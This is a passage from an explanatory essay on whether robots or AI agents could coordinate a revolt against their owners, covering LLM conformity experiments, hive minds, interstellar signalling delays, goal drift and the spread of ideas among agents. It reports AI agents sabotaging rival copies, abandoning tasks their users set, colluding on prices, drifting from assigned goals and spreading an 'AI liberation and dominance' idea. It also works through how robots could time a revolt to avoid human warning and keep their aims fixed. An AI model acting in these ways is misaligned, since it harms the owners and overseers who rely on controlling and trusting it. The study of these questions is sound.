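Here m is the option's lead, its share of the group minus the other option's share, so a 60–40 majority has a lead of 0.2. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it always joins the bigger side. Physicists use the same equation for atoms lining up in a magnet. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model followed it, but the preprint lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception because it sometimes went against small majorities.

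Suppose that β is 1.5 and the group is split 60–40. The next agent has a 65% chance of choosing the leading option, so the lead tends to grow. It stops growing when the chance of choosing the option equals the share that already supports it, which happens when

m = tanh(βm)

For β = 1.5, the solution is a lead of about 0.86, or a split of 93 to 7. If β is 0.5, a 60–40 majority gives the next agent only a 55% chance of joining it, and the lead shrinks toward zero. When m is small, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so a small lead tends to grow if β is above 1 and to shrink if β is below 1.

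Unanimity requires a stronger pull toward the majority. Even when everyone agrees, an agent with a β of 3 has about a 1 in 400 chance of choosing the other option. A group of 50 such agents will usually have no dissenters, while a group of 1,000 will usually have two or three. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of N agents can quickly reach unanimity only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, and would be 6.9 for a million robots.

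In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. The estimated limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

According to the university's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), a group beyond the limit starts to split into two factions that each stick to their decision. This is misleading because the agents had no memory and so couldn't stick to a decision. If β is between 1 and the level needed for unanimity, a large majority persists while individual dissenters come and go. A revolt joined by 93% of robots would hardly be a failure just because it wasn't unanimous. A starting group of 150 Llama agents did break into smaller groups, but only because the researchers separated the two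 camps whenever agreement was incomplete.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment began with half the group on each side, while a revolt begins with almost everyone still working. The formula describes the same S-shaped curve that Macy and Evtushenko used for rioters, with every threshold set at 50%, so a strong pull towards the majority would keep the robots obedient.

The experiment also had no correct answer, no differences in what the agents knew and no practical consequences. De Marzo says in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That depends on the rewards, since some would encourage free riding.

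The agents could also see everyone's choice. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced the agents in this and other simulations with simple statistical models, and argues that how well these models work depends mainly on what each agent perceives. One average agent can stand in for all of them if they all react to the same population-wide figure, but not if each reacts to its neighbours. Robots that see only their own street may follow the majority there, while robots on the next street follow the opposite one.

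### When the majority overrides a preference

Real robots would rarely be indifferent between working and striking. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of political and social opinions. They added a term h for the model's own bias, so that the formula became

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

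Suppose that β is 2 and that robots slightly prefer work, so h is −0.1 for striking. If half are on strike, the next robot to decide has a 40% chance of striking. If 65% are on strike, its chance is 69%, and the strike grows until more than 96% have joined. The tipping point is close to 60%, so a strike at 55% shrinks to about 1%. Robots that would all rather work can therefore keep a strike going indefinitely once enough of them have joined.

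Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B behaved similarly. When they started evenly divided between two views on how to classify gender, they consistently moved towards self-identification. When about 90% started with the opposite view, almost every group kept that view. But on energy, groups running on the same model always ended up preferring renewables to fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. "Misalignment" here means that a group settled on a view it would not have reached from an even start, and the view need not be dangerous.

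The researchers also added agents that never changed their minds and later removed them. In one run, 35 of these agents moved 50 ordinary ones to the opposite view on gender, and the 50 kept that view after the 35 were removed. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents can do this, but 35 is not small next to 50. Still, an outsider might need to keep such agents in the group only temporarily.

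### Organisations with offices and rules

Members of an organisation leave some decisions to officers or a voting procedure. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that such a group can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that differ from its members'. Suppose three robots run a union that should strike only if the scrapping rule harms robots and a strike would end the rule.

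| Robot | Does the rule harm robots? | Would a strike end it? | Should the union strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gardener | Yes | No | No |
| Cleaner | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the union follows the majority in every column, it accepts both reasons for striking but refuses to strike. It could be consistent by voting only on the reasons and acting on the result, but then it would strike even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. That decision would be the union's own, not that of a majority of robots. The union still isn't a hive mind, because the gardener can stay at work when the union strikes.

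*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that advanced AI agents could form group agents of this kind, such as fully automated companies. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to every employee. An AI chief executive might be able to, which would make central control easier. The report leaves open how much near-identical agents would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from having different specialists.

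Current AI agents make poor organisations. Anthropic gave swarms of agents 12 hours to build an open-world fantasy game. The swarms had either no set structure, prescribed roles or a chief executive, but this made little difference, and all the games were bad. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes to the code and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts because each largely kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

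The agents did better when they could divide the work easily. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in a set of open-source programs, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. The two were about equally efficient in the core code they both searched.

### Copies loyal to their lineage

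In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, or software copies of human brains, which nobody has yet made. He defined a superorganism as a group of related copies, each ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. This loyalty could begin with ordinary self-interest, because an emulation that expects to become two copies, and cares equally about both, would want them to care equally about each other.

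A superorganism could save a worker in its best state, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start a fresh one for the next job. Regular resets would also stop the copies' values from drifting apart. Shulman imagines a war in which an attacker could destroy the enemy by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine because it could replace the dead by making more copies.

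Such a group would have little trouble with free riders, but its members would still make their own decisions. Two loyal copies with different information might send the same convoy in opposite directions. Like robots that identify with their weights, the members would also have little reason to revolt over a scrapping rule.

Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. He also thought keeping values identical would be expensive in a large system, where different parts must adapt to different conditions. Replacing every worker with a copy of one original would lose those adaptations. Contracts and property rights might achieve most of the same gains more cheaply.

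Shulman suggests that two rival superorganisms could also enforce a peace treaty through inspection teams containing copies from both sides. Resetting the inspectors regularly would keep them from passing secrets to their own side. This could address the lack of trust between factions A and B, though they would have to agree on who ran the computers.

Today's agents don't form a superorganism just because they share weights. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The instances interfered with each other's work, and with every model tested, they soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging their rivals. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes.

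Later models were better at reaching a truce. Mythos 5 did so in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to choose the language, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them. Such agents can settle disputes among themselves, but these disputes arose because each agent put its own instructions before the aims of its copies.

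### Joined minds and single controllers

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) discuss people who connect their brains directly. A light connection would just give two people a better way to exchange information now and then. Only a full connection would clearly make them a hive mind, since each could use everything the other knew and they might be left with a single stream of conscious thought.

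The connection between the two halves of a human brain has 200 to 250 million fibres, while an implant that Sotala and Valpola cite had 96 electrodes. Sotala and Valpola propose an artificial extension of the brain as a more practical way to link minds. The extension might also support several streams of attention that share one memory. Whether those streams would form a hive mind depends on whether one could act against the others.

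Sotala and Valpola suggest that joining minds could solve the free-rider problem by making each member's desires the same as the group's. Joining them would also pool what the members know. Anthropic tested groups of four agents by dividing the facts about a decision among them so that the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts, as a fully joined mind would have, was right almost every time.

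The simplest hive mind is one controller with many bodies. If a single program in a data centre decided everything a million household robots did, no individual robot could support or oppose a revolt, because only the program would make decisions.

### The geth and their heretics

The geth, a machine people in the *Mass Effect* video games, are harder to classify. A single geth program has only rudimentary intelligence, but programs become more intelligent when they network with others nearby. They make decisions by consensus. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, most geth bodies hold about a hundred programs, but one called Legion holds 1,183, which lets it speak and operate far from other geth.

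Yet the geth split when the villain Saren sought their help. A minority followed him, and the majority let them leave and called them heretics. Gamicus' *Geth* puts the heretics at perhaps 5% of the population. The player has spent the previous game fighting them, believing they were the whole geth people.

A geth body is a small hive, because its programs must act through the same body, but the geth as a whole are a population that usually agrees. If they had been a single hive mind, some of them could not have accepted Saren's offer while the others refused it. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, a geth unit in *Mass Effect 3* can also dissolve itself into the consensus to give all the others true intelligence, which is the kind of sacrifice Shulman expected from a superorganism.

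A hive can be undecided, but it can't contain a faction while it remains a single agent. In the account of attention that Sotala and Valpola use, regions of the brain support competing interpretations of what the eyes see, and the one with the most support wins. The losing interpretation doesn't get control of part of the body. A faction needs some way to act on its own decision, and once part of a hive can do that, the hive has split into at least two agents.

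### Cutting off a member

Putting a robot out of contact, the earlier test for different kinds of revolt, would also tell these groups apart.

| Group | Is it a hive mind? | What a severed member does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | No | Carries on as before |
| Majority followers | No | Falls back on its own preference |
| Organisation | No, though the organisation may be an agent | Follows its last orders or ignores them |
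| Loyal lineage | No | Keeps serving the lineage, but may drift without resets |
| Fully joined minds | Yes | Becomes a separate mind without the others' knowledge |
| One controller, many bodies | Yes | Stops, unless it carries a copy of the controller |

People fighting a hive would therefore want to jam its communications. This would work best against a single controller with simple bodies. If each body carried a copy of the controller, jamming would turn one enemy into thousands, all with the same aims and memories up to that moment. The copies might become rivals if the hive's goal was indexical, such as its own survival. Long separation, for example by signal delays between stars, would give them more to disagree about.

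Jamming may disrupt a population of individuals less than a hive mind, because individual agents can coordinate without private messages. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of three to eight agents competed to sell the same product. They agreed on minimum prices within three rounds when they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny without one by watching a public listings board.

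### What a hive gains and risks

The million robots in the free-rider example did not revolt, although a revolt by all of them would have gained each one 1,000 for an expected loss of 10. A hive mind with a million bodies makes a single decision, whether to risk 10 million for a gain of one billion, and it revolts. It doesn't need promises, leaders or a siren to coordinate its bodies. But if it decides against revolt, there is no discontented minority that could start one.

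A hive also makes only one judgment. Suppose 101 robots have to judge whether a revolt would succeed, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. A hive that judges no better than one robot will be right 60% of the time, and when it is wrong it will commit every body to the mistake. Pooling information might make the hive's judgment much better than one robot's, but pooling couldn't correct a flaw in its reasoning. Separate robots with the same weights might also share that flaw and so lose much of the benefit of voting.

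A hive mind is similarly at risk of being captured by an intruder, who would need to change only its single controller. In the example above, the intruder would have to win over about 60% of the majority-following robots before the rest followed. A maker trying to end a hive's revolt would also need to change only the controller. The hive could protect itself by giving ten of its bodies minds of their own and letting each veto a revolt. But those ten could then bargain for better terms or side with people, so the hive would have factions.

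## Distance, delay and separate development

A hive mind could run a million household robots in one country because a radio signal crosses a country in a few thousandths of a second. Signals between stars take much too long for that kind of control. No message can travel faster than light, which takes a little over four years to get from the Sun to its nearest neighbouring star and about 100,000 years to cross the disc of the Milky Way.

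Suppose people have settled thousands of stars and taken robots with them. At a star 50 light years from Earth, the robots rebel and broadcast a call for others to join. The governor broadcasts a warning the same day. Both messages reach Earth 50 years later, so Earth's robots and their owners hear the news at the same time. The rebels can gain time only by sending their call before they act, in a form that people don't notice.

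Distance also makes a local revolt harder to stop. If Earth sends ships as soon as it hears of the revolt, they can't arrive until at least 100 years after it began. A revolt that takes a year to win is over before anyone at another star knows about it. The same delay makes a galaxy-wide revolt harder to organise.

A hive mind spread across star systems would have to choose between acting quickly and acting as one. If half its bodies are on Earth and half are at the nearest star, exchanging a question and answer takes more than eight years, while the owners could cut the power within hours. If each half is free to act alone, the hive has become two agents that started out alike. Thinking faster makes the delay worse, because a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would wait the equivalent of 8,000 years for a reply.

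Science fiction often removes the delay. Ursula K. Le Guin's novels have the ansible, a device that sends messages instantly over any distance, and the ancient AI in *Stellaris* can signal machines across the galaxy. With ansibles, robots at a thousand stars could bargain and choose a date as easily as robots in one city, which would remove most of the obstacle, though people could warn one another just as easily. But if the ansible sometimes failed, the robots would still have the problem that numbers 12 and 14 had when they tried to agree by private message to stop work at noon.

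### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists usually describe this problem with two generals. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version in which two divisions of an army camp on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour but may get lost or captured.

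General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A can't tell that it arrived, so A waits for a reply. B replies, but then needs to know that the reply arrived. As with the two robots, whoever sent the last message is always unsure whether it arrived.

No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan worked with five. Whoever sends the fifth must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the fifth message is lost, so four messages would do. The same reasoning eliminates the fourth message, then the third, the second and the first. The generals would then have to attack together without communicating, which is impossible because they had not agreed beforehand to attack. The only way to guarantee that neither general ever attacks alone is for neither to attack.

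Halpern and Moses proved a more general result about common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If messages may fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. The generals can't even guarantee that if one of them attacks, the other will attack eventually. Rebels on Earth and at the nearest star could exchange confirmations for a century, about two dozen messages in all, and still not be certain that the other side would join the revolt.

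Uncertainty about when, or whether, a message will arrive prevents common knowledge, while a known delay only postpones it. If everyone knew that messages always arrived after exactly four years, a call to revolt would become common knowledge four years after the rebels sent it. Halpern and Moses show that even a small uncertainty prevents this. If a message may arrive a day late, each further layer of "they know that we know" takes another day, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers.

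### Acting without certainty

Banks still record payments at several branches, and armies do attack together. Practical systems rely on conditions weaker than common knowledge, several of which Halpern and Moses describe.

| Weaker guarantee | What it requires | What it would give a galaxy-wide revolt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears of the plan within a set time of one another | Every message arrives within known limits | A gap of up to 100,000 years between the first robots to hear and the last |
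| Everyone hears of it eventually | Every message arrives, however late | Some robots hear long after the first revolts have failed |
| Everyone knows of it by a set date on their own clocks | Every message arrives before that date | A joint revolt, if the date is far enough ahead |
| Everyone very probably hears of it | Losses are rare, or the sender repeats the message | A joint revolt, with a small risk that some robots act alone |

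Probability is the easiest of these to improve. If one message in ten gets lost, a general who sends six copies has a one in a million chance of losing them all. Most real generals would attack on those odds. This assumes the losses are independent, though, and someone jamming every signal into a star system would stop all six copies.

When a bank's branches briefly hold different records, errors can occur. Halpern and Moses call this period a window of vulnerability. In a bank it may last less than a second, but in a revolt that spread at the speed of light it could last thousands of years, and people warned of the revolt could use that time to disarm their robots.

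### A date, a supernova or a rule

Governments and priests had to deal with slow messages long before space travel. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes how ancient Israelite communities relied on runners to learn that observers in Jerusalem had seen the new moon. According to the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, runners replaced signal fires after a rival community lit false ones. Communities too distant for the runners kept some festivals for two days to be sure of including the right day. Eventually the rabbis adopted a calendar that each community could calculate for itself.

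Instead of exchanging messages, rebels could also rely on something each group can work out alone, such as a date fixed before they separate. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the puzzle of the two generals assumes the generals have no initial plan to attack. Robots that agreed before leaving Earth to rise on 1 January 12000 would have such a plan, and they could use a shared clock to know when to act. Time runs about 0.5% slower on a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light, so its clock would be five years behind after a 1,000-year voyage, but the robots could calculate the correction. A synchronised revolt would also take people by surprise everywhere, since news from even the nearest star would arrive four years too late to warn them.

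The plan would have to stay secret for roughly 10,000 years. If there were 1,000 colonies, each with a 0.01% chance per century of discovering it, they would make ten discoveries on average before the date set for the revolt. Any one discovery would reveal the date for every colony, and the warning might have thousands of years to spread. The robots would also find it hard to call the revolt off, and those whose owners had freed them in the meantime would have no reason to take part.

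Two parties that have never spoken could use an event in the sky to choose the same moment, without a shared calendar. Astronomers who search for alien civilisations have studied this problem using the idea of a Schelling point, an option that stands out so clearly that people choose it without consulting one another. *Searching the SETI Ellipsoid with Gaia* (2022) examines the possibility that aliens would broadcast soon after seeing a supernova, an exploding star. The explosion's light reaches each star at a different time, so astronomers can calculate when such a broadcast from a given star should reach Earth.

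Robots at different stars that agreed to rise when they saw a certain supernova would rise in different years. If they acted at once, however, their owners would get no advance warning from an uprising elsewhere. The supernova's light travels straight to each star, while news of an uprising has to come by way of the star where it happened. That route is longer unless the supernova and the two stars lie in a straight line, and even then the news could arrive no earlier than the light.

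Machines that used a supernova as a shared signal would have to choose the star in advance. "The first supernova after we leave" could mean different explosions in different places, because light from a nearby one may arrive before light from an earlier one farther away. They could name Betelgeuse, which astronomers expect to explode within about 100,000 years. But they would not know how long their aims had to last, and dust would hide the explosion from parts of the galaxy.

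Robots could act more nearly simultaneously if they calculated when to start. Seto (2025), in *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling*, suggests that civilisations could combine a bright burst from outside the galaxy with the position of the galactic centre. Each would work out when the burst's light reached the centre, which is the same event for everyone. Seto's aim is to work out where and when to look for alien signals, but robots could start a countdown from the same event. They would need very precise measurements. The centre is about 27,000 light years from the Sun, and astronomers know the distance to about 0.5%, so robots near the Sun could be wrong by more than a century.

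Every copy could instead follow a rule that depends on local conditions, such as "rise when robots outnumber people by ten to one". This rule needs neither a clock nor a supernova, but it would produce many local revolts at different times, and people at stars where the revolt came later might have centuries of warning. A new colony with ten robots and a hundred settlers would not meet the condition, though the robots in *R.U.R.* would have met it everywhere.

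*Far coordination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a more flexible method, in which distant groups run the same computation or simulate one another to predict what the others will do. This extends Hofstadter's argument about identical reasoners to groups that can't talk. A simulation is useful only while it resembles the original, so the essay suggests that the groups reconnect periodically, perhaps every million years, to update their simulations. According to the essay, this would be feasible for a civilisation spread among stars but difficult for one spread among galaxies.

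### How drift would shrink the revolt

Robots can use a date or a supernova as a signal to act, but the signal doesn't ensure that they will still want to act. A local rule also requires them to keep interpreting it in the same way, and robots that had merged with people might not know whom to count. If robots rely on a simulation, either their aims must stay fixed or the simulation must change as their aims do.

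Suppose that every isolated population starts out willing, and that each has a 1% chance per century of ceasing to be. After one century 99% are still willing, and after two centuries 99% of those, or about 98%. If p is the chance of a change per century and n is the number of centuries, the expected share still willing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

About 37% would still join after 10,000 years, and under 1% after 50,000. The result depends heavily on the rate.

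| Chance of ceasing to be willing, per century | Still willing after 10,000 years | After 50,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The populations can do this calculation too. If each will rise only when it expects at least half of the others to join, then at a drift rate of 1% the revolt must come within about 6,900 years. After that, even the populations that still want a revolt will not rise, because they will expect too few others to join.

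Messages would help only over short distances. A declaration of support from a star 1,000 light years away is 1,000 years old when it arrives, and at the rate of 1% per century there is a 10% chance that the senders have since changed their minds. At 7,000 light years, the chance is about 50%. Robots that wanted to be 90% sure of their allies could count only on those within about 1,000 light years, a small part of the disc. Reconnecting every million years would be almost useless at that rate. Even at 0.01% per century, only about 37% of the populations would still be willing after a million years.

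These figures assume that an unwilling population never becomes willing again. If unwilling populations had the same 1% chance of changing back, the willing share would settle at about half. The figures also assume that the populations change independently. A flaw in the original design might make every copy lose interest after 3,000 years, so that the revolt fails everywhere at once.

### Whether aims can stay fixed

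Machines have an advantage over human colonists because they can compare their aims with a stored copy. Suppose each population keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption per century, and restores any copy that differs from the other two. The method fails only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same century, which has a probability of about 0.03%. After 10,000 years, about 97% of populations would still have their original aims, compared with 37% without the comparison.

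*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes that spacecraft that copy themselves should have both error correction and a limit on the number of generations, like the limit on how many times a human cell can divide. Together, these measures could stop mutations from accumulating and turning the probes into rival kinds.

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) accepts that accurate copying is possible but argues that sensible designers would have no reason to build a perfect probe. They would settle for low accuracy, letting errors build up until the probes stopped working. In another scenario, the errors divide the probes into predators and prey. Forgan (2019) modelled this in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* and found many stable outcomes in which both kinds survive, sometimes with more prey than predators.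 If household robots diverged in this way, other robots would be a greater threat to some of them than people would.

Error correction protects stored information, but robots also learn. Two robots may have perfect copies of the same weights and still want different things after a thousand years of different experience. If owners at one star pay wages while those at another scrap robots after two years, the robots will have different grievances without any copying error. Robots could preserve their aims better by refusing to learn, but they would be poor at running a colony on an unfamiliar planet, and probably at rebelling there.

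Current AI agents offer some evidence that history can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same. *Technical Report* (2025) tested agents in a simulated stock market and found some drift from the assigned goal in all of them. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation and told models to maximise profit while they received messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to their goal for 30 steps. But many of them drifted when they took over partway through from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test.

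In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to pursue profit. A robot's own past might similarly matter more to it than a new call to revolt from Earth. These were short simulations in which people supplied the goals, so they can't show how fast a machine society's goals would drift over 10,000 years. They suggest, though, that a robot's records deserve as much protection as its weights.

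### Cliques and singletons

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, studied a similar question about alien civilisations. One explanation for why none has contacted Earth is that they have all agreed not to. Forgan simulated civilisations appearing at different times and places in a broad ring around the galactic centre. A civilisation joined an existing group if a signal from the group's first member could have reached it before it emerged. Otherwise, it started its own group.

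Most of the model's settings produced several groups, which Forgan calls cliques. Even one very old and long-lived civilisation couldn't unite the whole galaxy. A single galaxy-wide group formed only if many civilisations appeared close together in time and lasted very long. The paper is inconsistent about how long, giving 250,000 years in one place and several million in another. Robots from Earth would start with an advantage over these aliens, because they would share an origin and could agree on a plan before they left. But Forgan points out that a clique's customs can change while it is isolated, and the model doesn't include that.

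In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democracy of agents with different goals rather than a hive mind. But a government of Earth, even a machine government that had taken the planet in a revolt, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

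Bostrom thinks a singleton could arise without a central government if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. It could also arise from a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents had adopted the code, the rest would gain by adopting it too. Robots with different aims might unite in this way, but only, Bostrom adds, if they could monitor and enforce compliance. If robots 1,000 light years away broke the code, the others would learn of it 1,000 years later, and any punishment would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. Among stars ten light years apart, detection and punishment could take as little as 20 years in total, so such a code might unite robots around neighbouring stars but not across a galaxy.

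Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, and suggests that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Across a galaxy, those controls would have to work at each star without waiting for instructions. He warns that without a singleton, colonies may race one another to claim and use up resources, as the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts. Robots that had escaped human control could end up in the same race.

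The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022) calculated that if a civilisation expands between galaxies at more than about 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupies will never reach its home galaxy, because the universe is expanding too quickly. Rebels at home could therefore never learn whether robots in those regions had joined them.

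## Hackability: machines converted rather than persuaded

Hackability is how easily an outsider can change an agent's aims or actions without its considered agreement. The more hackable robots are, the less their grievances and loyalties determine which side they fight on. For example, robots at a distant star may no longer want to join a revolt by the time a call from Earth reaches them, but a message that could rewrite their aims or take over their bodies would work anyway.

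### Persuasion, alteration and seizure

Suppose a household robot receives a message during the night and doesn't make breakfast in the morning. The message may have persuaded it to rebel, perhaps with a leaked memo proving that the maker could repair old robots cheaply instead of scrapping them. It may have exploited a flaw in how the robot processes text, so that the robot now wants to rebel whatever the facts are. Or it may have carried software that took control of the robot's motors, so that the robot still wants to make breakfast but can't.

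One way to tell these cases apart is to change the facts.

| What the message did | If the maker repeals the scrapping rule | Has the robot joined a revolt? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded it | It probably goes back to work | Yes |
| Altered its aims | It keeps rebelling | Yes, but with aims someone else gave it |
| Seized its controls | Its body does whatever the intruder wants | No |

The altered robot is the difficult case. It makes its own decisions and would defend them, so it is acting to escape its owner's authority. But its rebellion is not evidence that its owner treated it badly. And if the sender can alter it again whenever it disobeys, the robot is now under the sender's control instead of its owner's.

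Persuasion and alteration can overlap, since a memo might be true and also come in a form that robots of this model find almost impossible to doubt. Asking the robot whether it agreed to the change won't show which occurred, because an alteration could also make it approve of being altered. But robots have backups, so an investigator could start a copy saved before the change on a separate computer, describe the change and how it happened, and ask whether the copy would accept it. The investigator would have to describe the message without showing it, or the copy might be converted too.

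Even the copy's answer would not be neutral, because the maker trained the robot to want to serve and never asked whether it agreed. If a robot's aims count as its own only when it has agreed to them, its loyalty doesn't count either. A robot trained to be content might also reject every argument for revolt, including the good ones.

### The droid virus

A *Star Wars* story raises the same problem. According to Archivum's *Second Great Droid Revolution*, a fan wiki page, the cyborg Archa Sabis released a virus among the droids of the planet Coruscant. Police cruisers and construction droids rebelled, but the uprising soon failed. Archivum's *Droid supremacy* describes the virus as infecting the droids and inciting them to revolt. Those words suggest different things, because a droid could refuse incitement but not infection. Sabis may not have been in control of himself either, since Archivum's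 *Archa Sabis* attributes his madness to isolation and a virus in his own cybernetic brain.

Whether the droids joined a revolt depends on what the virus did. Suppose their programming had prevented them from disobeying. A virus that removed only this restraint would have let each droid do what it already wanted, so contented droids would have kept working. The rest would have been genuine rebels, and Sabis would have done little more than free them to act. A virus that instead made droids want to rebel would have affected the contented ones too.

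*Galactic History 43*, an entry from the video game *Star Wars: The Old Republic* reproduced on Jedipedia, gives a clearer account of an earlier uprising. An assassin droid, HK-01, reprogrammed thousands of droids of every model, and they subjugated several planets. After Jedi traced the signal that controlled them and destroyed HK-01, the droids returned to their original programming. If the whole army stopped rebelling when the signal stopped, HK-01 had commandeered it, although the wiki presents HK-01 as the leader of an ideological movement. By the same test, any droids that kept fighting after engineers had removed Sabis's virus would have joined the revolt willingly.

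The Republic had been debating whether owning droids amounted to slavery, but nobody raised the issue again after HK-01's uprising. A real government facing a robot strike might be tempted to blame a virus even if there wasn't one, because then it wouldn't have to bargain with the robots.

### How far a conversion can spread

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, to measure how a disease spreads. It is the average number of people each infected person infects. For robots, R can be the average number of others each converted robot converts. If R is 4, the first convert produces 4 more, those produce 16, and the tenth round produces about a million.

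If a share s of the robots resist, R becomes

4 × (1 − s)

This is below 1 once more than 75% resist, so each round of converts is smaller than the last on average and the conversion dies out. If 80% resist, for example, R is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 robots

Differences in design can have the same effect. Suppose the robots are an even mix of five equally common designs, and the conversion passes only between robots of the same design. Only a fifth of the robots that a converted robot meets can catch it, so R falls from 4 to 0.8. The outbreak again reaches about five robots out of a million.

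The country with three makers would be less safe, because its designs are not equally common. Even when R is above 1, some robots escape because converts increasingly meet robots that have already converted. If z is the share of vulnerable robots that eventually convert, then

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Here Rz is the average number of successful attempts that would reach each robot, and e^(−Rz) is the chance that none does. The table applies this to three messages that each work on only one maker's robots.

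| Maker whose robots are vulnerable | Robots | R | Robots eventually converted, if the outbreak takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500,000 | 2.0 | About 400,000 |
| Second | 300,000 | 1.2 | About 94,000 |
| Third | 200,000 | 0.8 | A handful |

Real robots might not mix evenly. If the five equally common designs each had a private company network, so that 80% of a robot's contacts shared its design, R would be 3.2 instead of 0.8. Conversion might also sometimes work between designs. If it succeeded a tenth as often between designs as within one, R under even mixing would rise from 0.8 to 1.12, enough to convert about 20% of all robots. With even mixing, the outbreak can take off once the success rate between designs exceeds a sixteenth of the rate within them.

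The model also assumes that robots resist independently. In a monoculture, a message that works on one robot probably works on almost all of them, so a population in which exactly 75% resist is unlikely. The average, R, can also mislead. If one convert in a hundred converts 400 others and the rest convert nobody, R is 4, but 99 outbreaks in 100 end with the first robot. An intruder who controls the maker's update server can alter every robot directly, so R doesn't matter in that case.

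### An experiment with self-spreading ideas

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments on ideas that lead AI agents to pass them on. The work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL. An automated search developed the messages carrying these ideas by repeatedly changing them and keeping the versions that spread best.

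In one experiment, six agents shared a programming job. The researchers gave one of them an idea to spread, which was either whale welfare, AI welfare, one country's dominance, or AI systems' liberation and dominance over people. That agent could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its notes to its future self clearly advocated the idea.

The harmless ideas generally spread among agents on all the models tested. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents switched from their programming job to working on software for translating whale sounds, and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email. The liberation idea spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

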